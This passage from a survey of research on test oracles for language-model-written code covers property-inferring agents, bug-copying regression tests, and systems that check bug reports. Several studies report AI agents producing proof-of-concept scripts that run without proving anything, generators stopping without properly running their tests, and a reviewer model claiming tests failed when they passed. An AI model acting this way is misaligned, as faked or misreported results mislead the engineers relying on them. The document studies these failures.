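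Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the failures behind the single-program average came from one very bad program, which had 10,469, and a single bad program is the easiest kind to outvote. In the contest study, the best pairing of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its strongest model achieved alone. One good model may therefore do better than a vote, so it is worth checking this first.

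### The previous version of the code

The old version of a program can serve as an oracle even if nobody has written a specification. This works well when a change should preserve behaviour, such as one that makes a function faster. When a change is supposed to alter behaviour, somebody has to judge whether each difference was intended. Meta faces this problem when it compares a change with its parent version.

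An old version can't reveal bugs it already contains. Tools that record the code's current behavior and treat it as correct have the same limitation, which *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) attributes to regression oracles in general. If such a tool runs the faulty three-sum function on [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], it will save the duplicated triplet as the expected output.

Language models can make this mistake even when they aren't told to record current behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%. Checking that new tests pass and reach the changed lines won't catch this mistake, because a test that has copied the bug will do both.

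### Properties, and an agent that infers them

A test can check a property of the output instead of comparing it with an exact answer. For three-sum, every returned triplet must add up to zero, and reversing the sign of every input number must reverse the signs in the answer. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies both rules, so property checks can miss serious bugs. They are most useful when there is no single expected output, such as when a function returns random numbers.

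The agent built by Maaz and colleagues finds such properties itself. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it works in six steps:

1. Determine whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read the documentation, source code and function signatures.
3. Propose properties, and look at the code that calls the function to learn which inputs it should accept.
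4. Write the properties as tests for Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs.
5. Run the tests and examine the results. If a failure looks like a false alarm, return to step 4. If a test passes, check that it tests something meaningful.
6. If the bug seems genuine, write a report with a short script that reproduces it and, where possible, a fix.

The prompt tells the agent to test only properties that are explicit in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it.

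Maaz and colleagues chose 15 packages from the standard library, 15 well-known third-party packages, and 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. These 100 packages contained 933 modules, and the agent's 984 reports covered 786 of them. The run cost $5,474, or $5.56 a report.

Of the 50 sampled reports, 56% described valid bugs, but only 32% were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The researchers calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. This estimate is slightly low because they drew the sample from the higher-scoring 80% of reports, though developers who know their own code could probably direct the agent better. By the same calculation, a bug worth reporting costs about $17, not counting the time spent reading reports.

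They then used what they had learned to write a stricter scoring guide and had the model rescore all the reports. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid and 17 were also worth sending. Ranking therefore gave an engineer a much better list to start with, but the list covered only about 2% of the reports.

The best example is a bug in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. The Wald distribution produces only non-negative numbers, so the agent checked NumPy's samples for negative values and found some. The code subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which can lose most of the accurate digits and make a small positive result negative. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. A test that compared samples with an expected output would have struggled to catch this bug because each sample is random.

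Other properties were just as simple. A function in an Amazon cloud toolkit splits a dictionary into chunks, and the agent checked that joining the chunks gave back the original dictionary. The check failed because the function kept returning the first chunk. In another package, a function gave every list the same hash. The researchers reported five bugs, including these two and the NumPy bug, and sent fixes for four. Maintainers had merged three of the fixes when the paper appeared.

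The fifth was the Easter report, where the agent had inferred a property that the maintainers never intended, as it had with LookupDict. In both cases the code did break the property, so running the test again would only have confirmed the failure. A better input generator wouldn't have helped. The agent needed evidence of what the maintainers wanted, and for LookupDict that evidence was in an old GitHub discussion.

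### Crashes, and an agent that investigates failures

Checking for crashes is the oracle that takes the least effort, and fuzzers can do it over millions of inputs. It works well for code that should never crash, but in ordinary Python code an error is often the correct response to a bad input.

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three Python frameworks for building AI agents. Two developers labelled 1,000 distinct errors and failed checks collected in the study. Only 28 were real bugs, so treating every failure as a bug gives a precision of 2.8%. Looking only for crashes would also have missed most of the 40 new bugs the system eventually found, because 32 of them produced no unexpected error.

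LogicHunter passes each failure to an agent that can search the source code, look up documentation and run small scripts. The agent must investigate for several rounds before giving a verdict, and the system reports a bug only if the agent reaches that verdict in each of four separate sessions. With GPT-5-mini, precision was 91% and recall 72%. For the 1,000 failures, that means the agent caught about 20 of the 28 bugs and raised about two false alarms. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, reached only 29% precision when it judged from the test and the error message alone.

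In matching runs, requiring all four sessions to agree raised precision from 67% to 91% but lowered recall from 86% to 71%. The sessions share a model, so they are unlikely to be fully independent, but they evidently disagreed on bad reports often enough for the rule to be useful. The agent also missed about 40% of a separate set of known bugs, some of which needed outside services or complicated set-ups to confirm. It is therefore better suited to a team with too many failures to investigate than to one that must catch every failure.

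### The attacker's own prediction

An attacker with only a specification can always try to predict the answer on its own. Liang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which had to write five complete tests for each contest problem without seeing any code or running anything. Only 29% of the tests were correct. With correct expected outputs, the inputs could have exposed 24% of a collection of faulty programs. After the researchers discarded the tests with wrong expected outputs, the rest exposed 12%.

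Training raised the share of correct tests to 43%, but the share of faulty programs exposed rose only to 14%. A version trained with no reward for exposing faulty programs got 47% of its tests right, but its inputs could expose only 22% of the faulty programs, a smaller share than before training. Part of its gain in accuracy came from choosing easier inputs. An attacker whose tests are nearly always right may therefore find few bugs, because tests like `three_sum([0, 0, 0])` are easy to get right and seldom expose any.

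*Nexus* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2025) runs code to try to improve the predicted outputs. A model first proposes an expected output for each input. Four agents then criticise it: one checks the wording of the specification, one considers edge cases, one looks for general properties the output should satisfy, and one works through a likely algorithm by hand. Another agent combines their views into a single answer.

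Next, a model writes its own version of the function from the documentation, and the system runs the proposed tests on it. If a test fails, the model sees the error and revises the expected output, for up to five rounds.

Accuracy with GPT-4.1-Mini rose from 80.2% to 93.7% on HumanEval. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of contest problems, it rose from 45.6% to 56.7% according to the paper's tables, although the abstract gives 57.7%. Discussion among agents produced most of the gain on HumanEval but none on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy was 45.4% until the system also ran code. On a third benchmark, TestEval, discussion raised accuracy from 55% to 59%, and running code raised it to 81%.

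Models are apparently better at writing a program to compute an answer than at computing the answer themselves. But the program Nexus writes may be wrong. When the program and the expected output disagree, the system changes the expected output, so a faulty program can replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Both can also reflect the same misreading, and then the error goes undetected. On these benchmarks, the revisions helped more often than they hurt.

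Even with 93.7% accuracy on individual answers, Nexus predicted the right answer for all 20 inputs to a function on only 66% of the HumanEval functions. Huang and colleagues also found that most wrong tests had a bad expected output rather than a bad input, which suggests that builders should focus on the oracle.

### Should the model that writes the answer see the code?

An attacker that reads the code may copy the code's bugs into the expected output. When no official solution can supply the answer, a sensible compromise is to let one model read the code and choose the input, then have a fresh session predict the output from that input and the specification, without the code. Nexus predicts outputs from documentation alone, but it doesn't aim its inputs at a particular piece of faulty code.

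This separation seems uncommon. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) found that 75% of the prompts for generating oracles included the program under test and only 30% included a specification.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tried the compromise. Five models wrote code for problems from four benchmarks, and models also wrote the tests. The test inputs made 32% to 39% of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but the tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults because their expected outputs were wrong or too weak to reveal the difference.

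The researchers then hid the code and asked for new expected outputs, using only the task description and the inputs that had triggered faults. Detection improved by around 6.6% on average, but most of the triggered faults still went undetected, whether that figure means percentage points or a relative increase. The researchers had kept only the hardest faults for each task, so an attacker should do better on ordinary bugs.

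*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Five models wrote oracles for ten real Java bugs, working from a plain-language requirement for each bug without seeing the source code. Their oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the software's behaviour. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the buggy and fixed code, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered, which a normal specification rarely does.

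Some evidence also favours showing models the code. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) took tests that exposed 36 real Java bugs, removed the final checks, and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder to write new ones. A check counted as accurate if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Accuracy was 40.7% with only the rest of the test in the prompt, and 53.6% with the whole buggy class added.

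Much of that gain came from a rise in the share of checks that compiled, from 49% to 76%, presumably because the models could see which methods existed. Dividing accuracy by that share suggests that about 83% of the compiled checks were accurate when the models couldn't see the class, and 70% when they could. This calculation is rough, because the bugs for which a model could write a check that compiled without seeing the class may have been easier. But it fits the worry that faulty code misleads the model. Both models are old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

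As a middle option, a builder could test showing the function names, types and documentation to the model that writes the answer, while hiding the code inside the functions. That should fix many compilation errors without revealing the faulty logic.

Hiding the code also doesn't make the expected answer independent of the coder's mistakes. AgentCoder, for example, uses separate agents to write the code and design the tests, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) examines when such tests count as independent evidence. Suppose the coder misreads "three different positions" in the three-sum specification as "three different values" and returns nothing for [0, 0, 0]. A second session of the same model may misread the phrase the same way and expect an empty list. The wrong code would then pass the test, although neither session saw the other's work. Getting the expected answer from a different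 model makes this error more likely to be caught, though the experiments on voting suggest that different models will still share some misreadings.

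## How generated tests turn out wrong

An attacker can predict the wrong output, choose an invalid input, fail to create the objects the code needs, or write a check that is stricter than the specification. Most mistakes make correct code fail, which wastes an engineer's time but draws attention to the test. However, if the expected output repeats the code's own bug, the test passes and nobody examines it.

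### Six kinds of error

| Error | What the run shows | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden input | A crash or an odd result on an input the specification excludes | A validator rejects the input |
| Wrong expected output | A failed check, although the code gave the right answer | A correct version of the code fails too |
| Over-specified check | A failed check over a detail such as order or wording | Some correct programs pass and others fail |
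| Broken set-up or mock | A compilation error, an exception, or sometimes an ordinary failed check | The test fails on every version of the code |
| Unstable result | A failure on some runs only | The result changes when nothing else has |
| Expected output copied from faulty code | A pass | The test starts failing when someone fixes the bug |

A large company may need finer categories, as Meta's list of false-alarm patterns shows, but these six are enough for judging most reports.

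Three-sum needs no set-up, but most real code depends on other objects. A test has to create those objects or replace them with imitations called mocks. *CITYWALK* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a C++ library that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. In one, GPT-4o tried to mock an object whose methods the mocking tool couldn't replace, so the test didn't compile. In the other, the test gave a YAML tag the wrong type and then expected the result for a different type. That test compiled and ran, but failed its check. An engineer reading only the failure message would suspect the expected output or the code, although the mistake was in the set-up.

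Over-specified checks often require an exact error message, a particular order, or more decimal places than the specification guarantees. A test written to fit one reference patch can also be over-specified.

Unstable results can come from random numbers, the clock, network calls or files left over from an earlier run. In Python, the order of a set of strings can change each time the program starts, so a test that compares that order with a fixed list will pass only sometimes. But the code itself may also be unstable, for example if two threads write to the same variable, so an engineer should find out why the result changes before discarding the report.

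### How often each error occurs

In October 2025, as a preliminary study for Nexus, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write complete tests from the descriptions in seven benchmarks. They traced each wrong test by hand to its input or its expected output. Errors in the expected output accounted for 80% of the wrong tests on LiveCodeBench, 89% on HumanEval and 91% on HumanEval-Pro, a harder version of HumanEval. The shares on three other benchmarks were within the same range, and on TestEval none of the errors came from the input.

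These percentages are shares of the wrong tests, so they don't show how often the model's tests were wrong. The paper also doesn't give counts. The percentages could come from as few as nine wrong tests for HumanEval and 69 for LiveCodeBench, so small differences between benchmarks may be due to chance.

LiveCodeBench had the highest share of bad inputs, about 20%, probably because contest problems set strict limits on what a program may receive.

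*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much larger count. Four models, each prompted in four ways, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. The researchers ran the resulting 14,320 test files against the original functions.

| Outcome | Test files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ran and passed | 10,329 | 72.1% |
| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
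| Contained only a placeholder | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Stopped with an uncaught exception | 707 | 4.9% |
| Expected a result the function does not give | 623 | 4.4% |
| Timed out | 42 | 0.3% |
| Other or unclassified | 109 | 0.8% |

The paper reports the 623 wrong expectations as 15.6%, which is their share of the 3,991 files that failed or contained only a placeholder. They make up 4.4% of all files. That rate looks very good compared with the results of Liang and colleagues, whose small model got only 29% of its tests right on contest problems.

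However, the two figures measure different abilities. Liang's model was given only a specification, while the models in the Java study could read the function, which the study assumed was correct. A model could therefore score well by working out what the code does, even if that meant reproducing a bug. This makes the 4.4% a poor guide to how often an attacker will be wrong about what code should do.

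Broken set-ups were more common than wrong expectations. Of the files that didn't compile, 446 referred to private members of a class and 432 used names that didn't exist. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in C++ tests by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, where undefined names caused 733 of the roughly 1,900 compilation errors they list. These errors waste time but rarely mislead anyone, because the compiler output shows that the error is in the test. An uncaught exception is harder to interpret, since a broken set-up, a forbidden input or a real bug could have caused it.

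With GPT-5.4, 13.4% of the Java files failed or contained only a placeholder. The share was 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model that produced more than half of all the unusable files.

Neither study counts over-specified or unstable tests separately. The Java study could hardly have detected over-specified tests, because it compared each test with only one function. A test that required results in the exact order that function returns them would have passed and counted as good.

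### How a bug gets into the expected output

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. If that text includes a faulty function, the model can work out a test's expected output by tracing the function line by line. An accurate trace reproduces the function's wrong answer, so skill at reading code doesn't protect a model from this mistake.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. They excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each task kept the faulty program that failed the fewest.

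The models then wrote tests under different conditions. In a fresh session, a model saw only the task description. In a continued conversation, the faulty program appeared as the model's own previous reply, as if a programmer had asked for code and then for tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The earlier figures mean that the models detected 25% of faults in fresh sessions and about 14% in continued conversations. Every model did worse in continued conversations, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

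Starting a fresh session doesn't help if the prompt includes the code. When the researchers included the faulty program with the description in a new session, detection was 13 points lower on average than with the description alone. Removing the description lowered detection by about two more points, which was not statistically significant, so the models apparently made little use of the description once they could see the code.

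The tests written from the description alone often triggered the faults less frequently than the other tests, but they detected more of them. This suggests that their checks explain the higher detection, though the study did not examine the checks directly. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was between 95% and 99% in both fresh sessions and continued conversations, so a team that relied on it would not have noticed a problem.

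Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question their own tests didn't solve the problem. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost 80% more tests than it did from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. On the one benchmark where the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vaguer, the vague descriptions alone still beat the original descriptions plus code by 11 to 14 points.

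Bodicoat and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing a model the faulty class made its checks more accurate, but much of the gain came from more of the checks compiling. Konstantinou and colleagues let the models repair compilation errors in every condition, which would have removed most of that advantage. Together, the results support showing the model the names and types it needs while hiding the faulty logic.

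An attacker that works only from the description, without seeing the code, might expose more bugs but also raise more false alarms. This study doesn't measure those false alarms, because a test that wrongly fails on both the faulty and the correct program has no effect on the detection score.

### What copied bugs do later

A test that copies a bug from the code passes and hides the bug until someone fixes it. The test then fails on the corrected version, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

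*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, from October 2026, studies such tests using the history of the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers took 145 accepted pull requests (proposed changes) and inserted small faults into the functions involved. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass.

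The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the correct code:

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

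Tests that enforced the fault outnumbered those that revealed it by at least 3.5 to one in every project. The method explains part of this gap. Regression testing checks that a change hasn't broken existing behaviour, and tools for it commonly keep only tests that pass on the current code. A test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. The revealing tests in the table are ones that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to "correct" within six turns, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

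One of the inserted faults in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A reviewer with little time could start with tests that expect an error from an ordinary call.

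The researchers then reapplied each fault to later versions of the project and ran its test again. At the end of the history, after up to 49 more pull requests, 83% to 91% of the tests still accepted their fault. This is not very surprising, because an unedited test will usually keep accepting a fault that remains in the code. Almost all the other cases ended because a developer had rewritten the faulty code. Adding more faults to the same codebase, up to 24 at once, almost never made a test stop accepting its original fault.

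More worryingly, the projects' own tests rarely caught these faults. A developer's test later failed on 36% of them in SciPy, but on only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial and the study used a single, fairly small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to real bugs or stronger attackers.

### Repair that overwrites the right answer

Automatic test repair can hide a bug by changing the test that found it so that the test passes. *YATE* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that repairs generated Java tests. When a check on a number or a string fails, YATE replaces the expected value with the value the code produced. If a test requires a condition to be true and it is false, YATE reverses the check. If the code throws an exception, YATE usually rewrites the test to expect it, though it ignores exceptions caused by misused mocks. A model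 then edits any failing checks that these rules can't handle.

If an attacker's test correctly expected a single triplet from the faulty three-sum function, a repair of this kind would change the expected answer to the function's duplicated output and remove the only evidence of the bug.

The paper defends the method as regression testing, which records what the code does now so that later changes stand out. For that purpose, the current behaviour is the right answer. The paper says the repair produces "a semantically correct test from a semantically incorrect test", but this is true only if the code is correct. It acknowledges how hard it is to tell whether a passing check should fail, but doesn't list copied bugs among the threats to its results. It also notes that EvoSuite, an older test generator, and TestART, a newer one that uses a language model, correct expected values in a similar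 way.

By its own measures, YATE improved on a simpler use of the same model. When generating tests for whole classes, it raised the share of tests that passed from 51% to 90% and the mutation score from 22% to 41%. Neither measure can show whether a test has copied a bug from the code. Rewriting the expected value makes a test pass whether or not the code is right, and the mutation score measures only whether the tests detect changes to the current code.

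CITYWALK takes the safer approach of repairing syntax and compilation errors and deleting any test that still won't compile. This gets more tests running without deliberately changing their expected values, but a model could still change one by accident while rewriting a test. A builder who allows this kind of repair should therefore compare the checks before and after it.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* recommends that tools report a failing test as a possible bug instead of repairing or discarding it, as they do now. Such reports would need filtering. In the study's SciPy data, 90 tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code, while 555 failed on both. If a tool had reported all 645, only 14% of its reports would have identified the fault. The figure is 11% for both Qiskit and pandas. These tests still failed after a process meant to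 make them pass, so an attacker built to find bugs should do better, but it would still have to check its tests.

### Checking a test before trusting it

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. They are worth applying to important passing tests as well as failing ones, because a copied bug at first appears only as a pass.

1. Validate the input. A script should confirm that the input meets every constraint in the specification. This catches forbidden inputs, provided the validator is correct. For ordinary software, the constraints may have to come from documentation and from the code that calls the function.
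2. Run the test on a known-good version. This catches wrong expected outputs, broken set-ups and mocks, and over-specified checks that the good version happens not to satisfy. It also exposes a copied bug if the test passes on the code under attack but fails on the good version. An old release counts as known-good only for behaviour that someone has reason to trust. If no good version exists, the builder can at least try the same set-up with an example whose answer appears in the documentation.
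3. Rerun the test for stability. Each run should start in a fresh process. Five runs will catch most tests that fail half the time, since such a test has only a 3% chance of failing all five. A test that fails nine times in ten has a 59% chance of doing so, and needs far more runs.
4. Derive the answer a second way. A brute-force program, a property, or a different model that sees the specification but not the code can supply it. This catches wrong expected outputs and copied bugs when there is no good version to run, unless both derivations share the same misreading.
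5. Quote the line of the specification that supports the check. This catches over-specified checks and properties that nobody promised. A script can confirm that the quotation is real, but a person or another model has to decide whether it supports the check. Maaz and colleagues' instruction to test only explicit properties didn't prevent the LookupDict report, so a builder should demand the quotation itself.

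Each of the three wrong tests for the repaired three-sum function fails a different check. The validator rejects the first, which uses the two-number list. Without the validator, that test could easily have been accepted, because the repaired function and a brute-force search both return the expected empty list every time.

The second test, which expects the same triplet twice, fails on the repaired function. If the team had mistaken the faulty original for a known-good version, the test would have passed on it in every run, and the first check to expose the error would have been a brute-force search that removes duplicates.

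The third test accepts the triplets in only one order. It passes the first four checks because a brute-force search finds the same two triplets. Only the last check catches the mistake, because the attacker can't quote a line that requires this order. The input and the expected triplets are correct, so the attacker can keep both and sort the answers before comparing them.

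## What running the test does to false positives

Running the test removes false bug reports that don't reproduce, such as the claim that three-sum mishandles four zeros. Other false reports do reproduce, but only because the test is wrong, so removing them requires checking the test itself. For example, a test that requires the repaired three-sum function to return a triplet twice fails on every run. Some false reports, such as the one about LookupDict, can pass both steps because the code does break a property that nobody intended it to have.

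### Precision depends on how much of the code is faulty

Suppose an attacker tests $N$ programs and files at most one report on each. A share $p$ of the programs is faulty, and the attacker has recall $r$, so it exposes $prN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ programs are correct. With a false-positive rate of $f$, the attacker wrongly reports $(1-p)fN$ of those. Precision is the number of real bugs divided by the number of reports, and $N$ cancels:

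$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, report a recall of 56.7%, a false-positive rate of 16.1% and a precision of 78.95% for a system in which one search writes programs and another writes tests against them. They don't state what share of the programs was faulty, but the three figures fit together only if it was about 52%. (They also use 56.7% for the share of solutions that pass the public tests and still hide bugs. That share would give a precision of 82%, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

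The next table keeps the same attacker and changes one thing at a time.

| Share of faulty programs | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 56.7% | 16.1% | 79% |
| 22% | 56.7% | 16.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 56.7% | 16.1% | 16% |
| 5% | 100% | 16.1% | 25% |
| 5% | 56.7% | 1.61% | 65% |

When 5% of solutions are faulty, finding every bug raises an attacker's precision from 16% to only 25%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises it to 65%. Someone who attacks mostly correct code should therefore work on checking tests before trying to find more bugs.

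Dividing the share of right reports by the share of wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

A report from this attacker multiplies the odds that a program is faulty by $r/f$, here about 3.5. Odds of 1 to 19 become 3.5 to 19, which is the 16% probability in the table.

All of this assumes that the attacker's recall and false-positive rate stay the same on different code, and they may not. A strong coder's bugs are probably harder to expose, which would lower recall. Vaguer specifications would raise the false-positive rate.

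### Tests that run but prove nothing

Agents often fail to throw out false bug reports even when they can run their own tests. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 192 bug reports on seven large projects, including Chromium, Firefox and SQLite. Half of the reports were true and half were false, and a language model had written 48 of the reports in each half, with people writing the rest. For each report, an agent had to either write a proof-of-concept test (a script, command or input that triggers the reported bug in the real software) or answer that this was impossible. The researchers checked every resulting test by hand.

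The AnyPoC paper compares its pipeline with two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code using Opus 4.5 and Codex using GPT-5.2-Codex, and runs the pipeline on the same models.

| System | False reports rejected, out of 96 | True reports rejected, out of 96 | True reports given a valid test | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 2 | 43 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC on Claude Code | 82 | 28 | 62 | $5.02 |
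| Codex | 14 | 9 | 47 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC on Codex | 92 | 33 | 61 | $2.61 |

The ordinary agents rejected only 4% and 15% of the false reports, while AnyPoC rejected 85% and 96%. Claude Code produced a test for 94 of the true reports and 92 of the false ones, so the existence of a test was almost no evidence that a report was true.

Zhao and colleagues counted a test as invalid for any of three reasons. In the three-sum example, suppose an agent must confirm that the repaired function returns duplicates. It might paste the old loop into a script and run that without calling the repaired function. It might call an internal helper with an unsorted list, although the public function always sorts the list first. Or its script might crash because of a missing package, and the agent might mistake the crash for the bug. Each script runs and produces output that looks like evidence. The researchers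 blame a bias towards apparent success, in which the model is asked for a test and delivers something that resembles one.

AnyPoC splits the work among three agents:

1. The analyzer reads the source code and checks the facts in the report before anyone writes a test. One false report on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, claimed that a Rust copy operation was unsafe when the pointer was null and the length zero. The analyzer compared two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.
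2. The generator writes a test, runs it and debugs it. A second prompt then tells it to run the final version again and save the logs, because some generators had stopped without running their test properly. The generator may give up at any point.
3. The checker starts without the generator's reasoning. It writes down what signal would show the bug, copies the test into a fresh workspace, runs it there, and looks for that signal. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could bring about the situation.

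In one case, the reported bug was that cutting a 64-bit number down to 32 bits could cause an overflow. The checker would accept the overflow as real only if it triggered an error from a sanitizer, a tool that detects such faults while a program runs. It ran the test in several settings, got no such error, and rejected the test.

On average, the analyzer made 72% of the rejections, the generator 21% and the checker 7%. The analyzer therefore rejected most of the false reports by reading the code carefully, before any test ran. Running tests might have caught many of the same reports if the analyzer hadn't already rejected them, so these shares don't show that running tests is unimportant. But the 96% doesn't measure how much running them reduces false positives.

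The choice of reports also slightly favours AnyPoC, because the researchers drew the 48 false reports written by a language model from those AnyPoC had already rejected during an earlier bug hunt. But AnyPoC did about as well on the 48 false reports written by people, rejecting 40 and 47. The gain in valid tests is less certain. On true reports written by people, AnyPoC produced 24 valid tests with Claude Code, compared with 17 for Claude Code alone, and 26 with Codex, compared with 24 for Codex alone.

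AnyPoC also rejected 28 and 33 of the 96 true reports. That may be worthwhile where most reports are false. In the earlier hunt, a simple reporting agent produced 1,214 reports on the seven projects, of which 48 (about 4%) were true. If the rates from the experiment apply to those reports, one for which Claude Code alone writes a test is still only 4% likely to be true. With AnyPoC, the likelihood rises to about 17% on Claude Code and 39% on Codex.

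The researchers ran Claude Code twice to match AnyPoC's cost. This gave them 366 tests to read, including valid tests for 56 of the true reports. AnyPoC gave them 82 tests, 62 of which were valid.

Three of the researchers used AnyPoC to narrow roughly 2,700 reports across 12 projects to 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 of them and adopted 46 of the tests for their own suites. Two further reports passed the analyzer, the run and the checker, but developers classed them as intended behaviour and revised the documentation because of them.

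### The same reviewer with and without test results

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of execution more cleanly by keeping the reviewer fixed and changing only what it read. The reviewer is a language model that reads a problem report from an open-source Python project and GPT-5.4's attempt to fix it, then answers accept, reject or uncertain. The project's official tests determine whether the fix is correct.

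Reading the fix alone helps a reviewer only a little, because the most common defect is an omission. One task was to make Django, a web framework, reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of query. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value was `in (True, False)`, plus a test. The check looks right, but it still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

The main comparison covered 90 defective attempts and 32 correct ones. In one condition, each reviewer got notes that matched the changed code to the requirements and listed possible omissions that nobody had checked. In the other, the same reviewer got the results of the official tests.

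| Reviewer | Recall with notes | False-positive rate with notes | Recall with test results | False-positive rate with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

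The columns for notes show that Llama rejected correct fixes slightly more often than defective ones, and that every reviewer's recall was less than 1.5 times its false-positive rate. By the odds formula, a rejection from any of them hardly changes the odds that the fix is bad.

The columns for test results look very good, but the official tests also decided which fixes counted as correct, so the reviewers were more or less given the answer. Guo and colleagues call these results an upper bound. Some reviewers still made mistakes. Qwen-2.5 (72B) rejected 47% of the correct fixes despite having proof that they were correct. Its version of the evidence still included unchecked warnings, which may have distracted it. In a separate set of 61 correct fixes, Llama rejected ten. In the cases the researchers examined, it wrote that the official tests had failed and cited a line showing that they had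 passed. When a test settles whether a fix is correct, a script should apply the result so that a model can't misread it.

#### Replacing the official tests with generated ones

New code has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also built a version that could work without them. It first rejects attempts that change no code, then those whose changes cause errors that static analysis can detect. Next, a model writes a test for the requested behaviour. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because that behaviour is missing, which removes tests that would pass on any code. The system then accepts the fix if it passes the test and rejects it if it fails. Llama-3.1 (8B) votes five times on any attempts still undecided.

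On 121 attempts by GPT-5.4, this version caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the correct fixes. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%. The automatic steps settled only 36 of the GPT-5.4 attempts and caused only two of the 21 false rejections. The other 85 attempts went to Llama, which had no solid evidence to judge them by and caused the remaining 19 false rejections.

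When a generated test failed, the fix was defective 82% of the time, compared with 74% across all 121 attempts. When it passed, the fix was correct 30% of the time, compared with 26% overall. The comparison is loose because the attempts that got a usable test may have had a different mix of correct and defective fixes. Still, the gain is small for a test that had already passed one sanity check. Some of the wrong tests were too strict and failed on the project's own fix, while others covered only part of the required behaviour and passed on a defective fix.

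A failure unrelated to the fix can be worse than no test. While developing the system, the researchers found that one such execution error led the reviewer to reject four of five correct fixes, and that static analysis would have rejected two correct fixes over errors they hadn't caused. Comparing the results before and after the fix removes both problems and requires only one extra run.

### Why a failed reproduction doesn't clear the code

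One run that triggers the fault is enough to confirm a bug. Dismissing a report is harder, because it means claiming that no input can trigger the fault. An attacker that gives up after an hour has shown only that it didn't find such an input. The AnyPoC experiment lost about a third of the true reports, either because the attacker gave up or because the analyzer rejected them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Evident, a system that replaces the test run with a static analysis able to cover all inputs at once. Evident works on warnings about Android kernel drivers. Existing tools had produced 200 such warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms.

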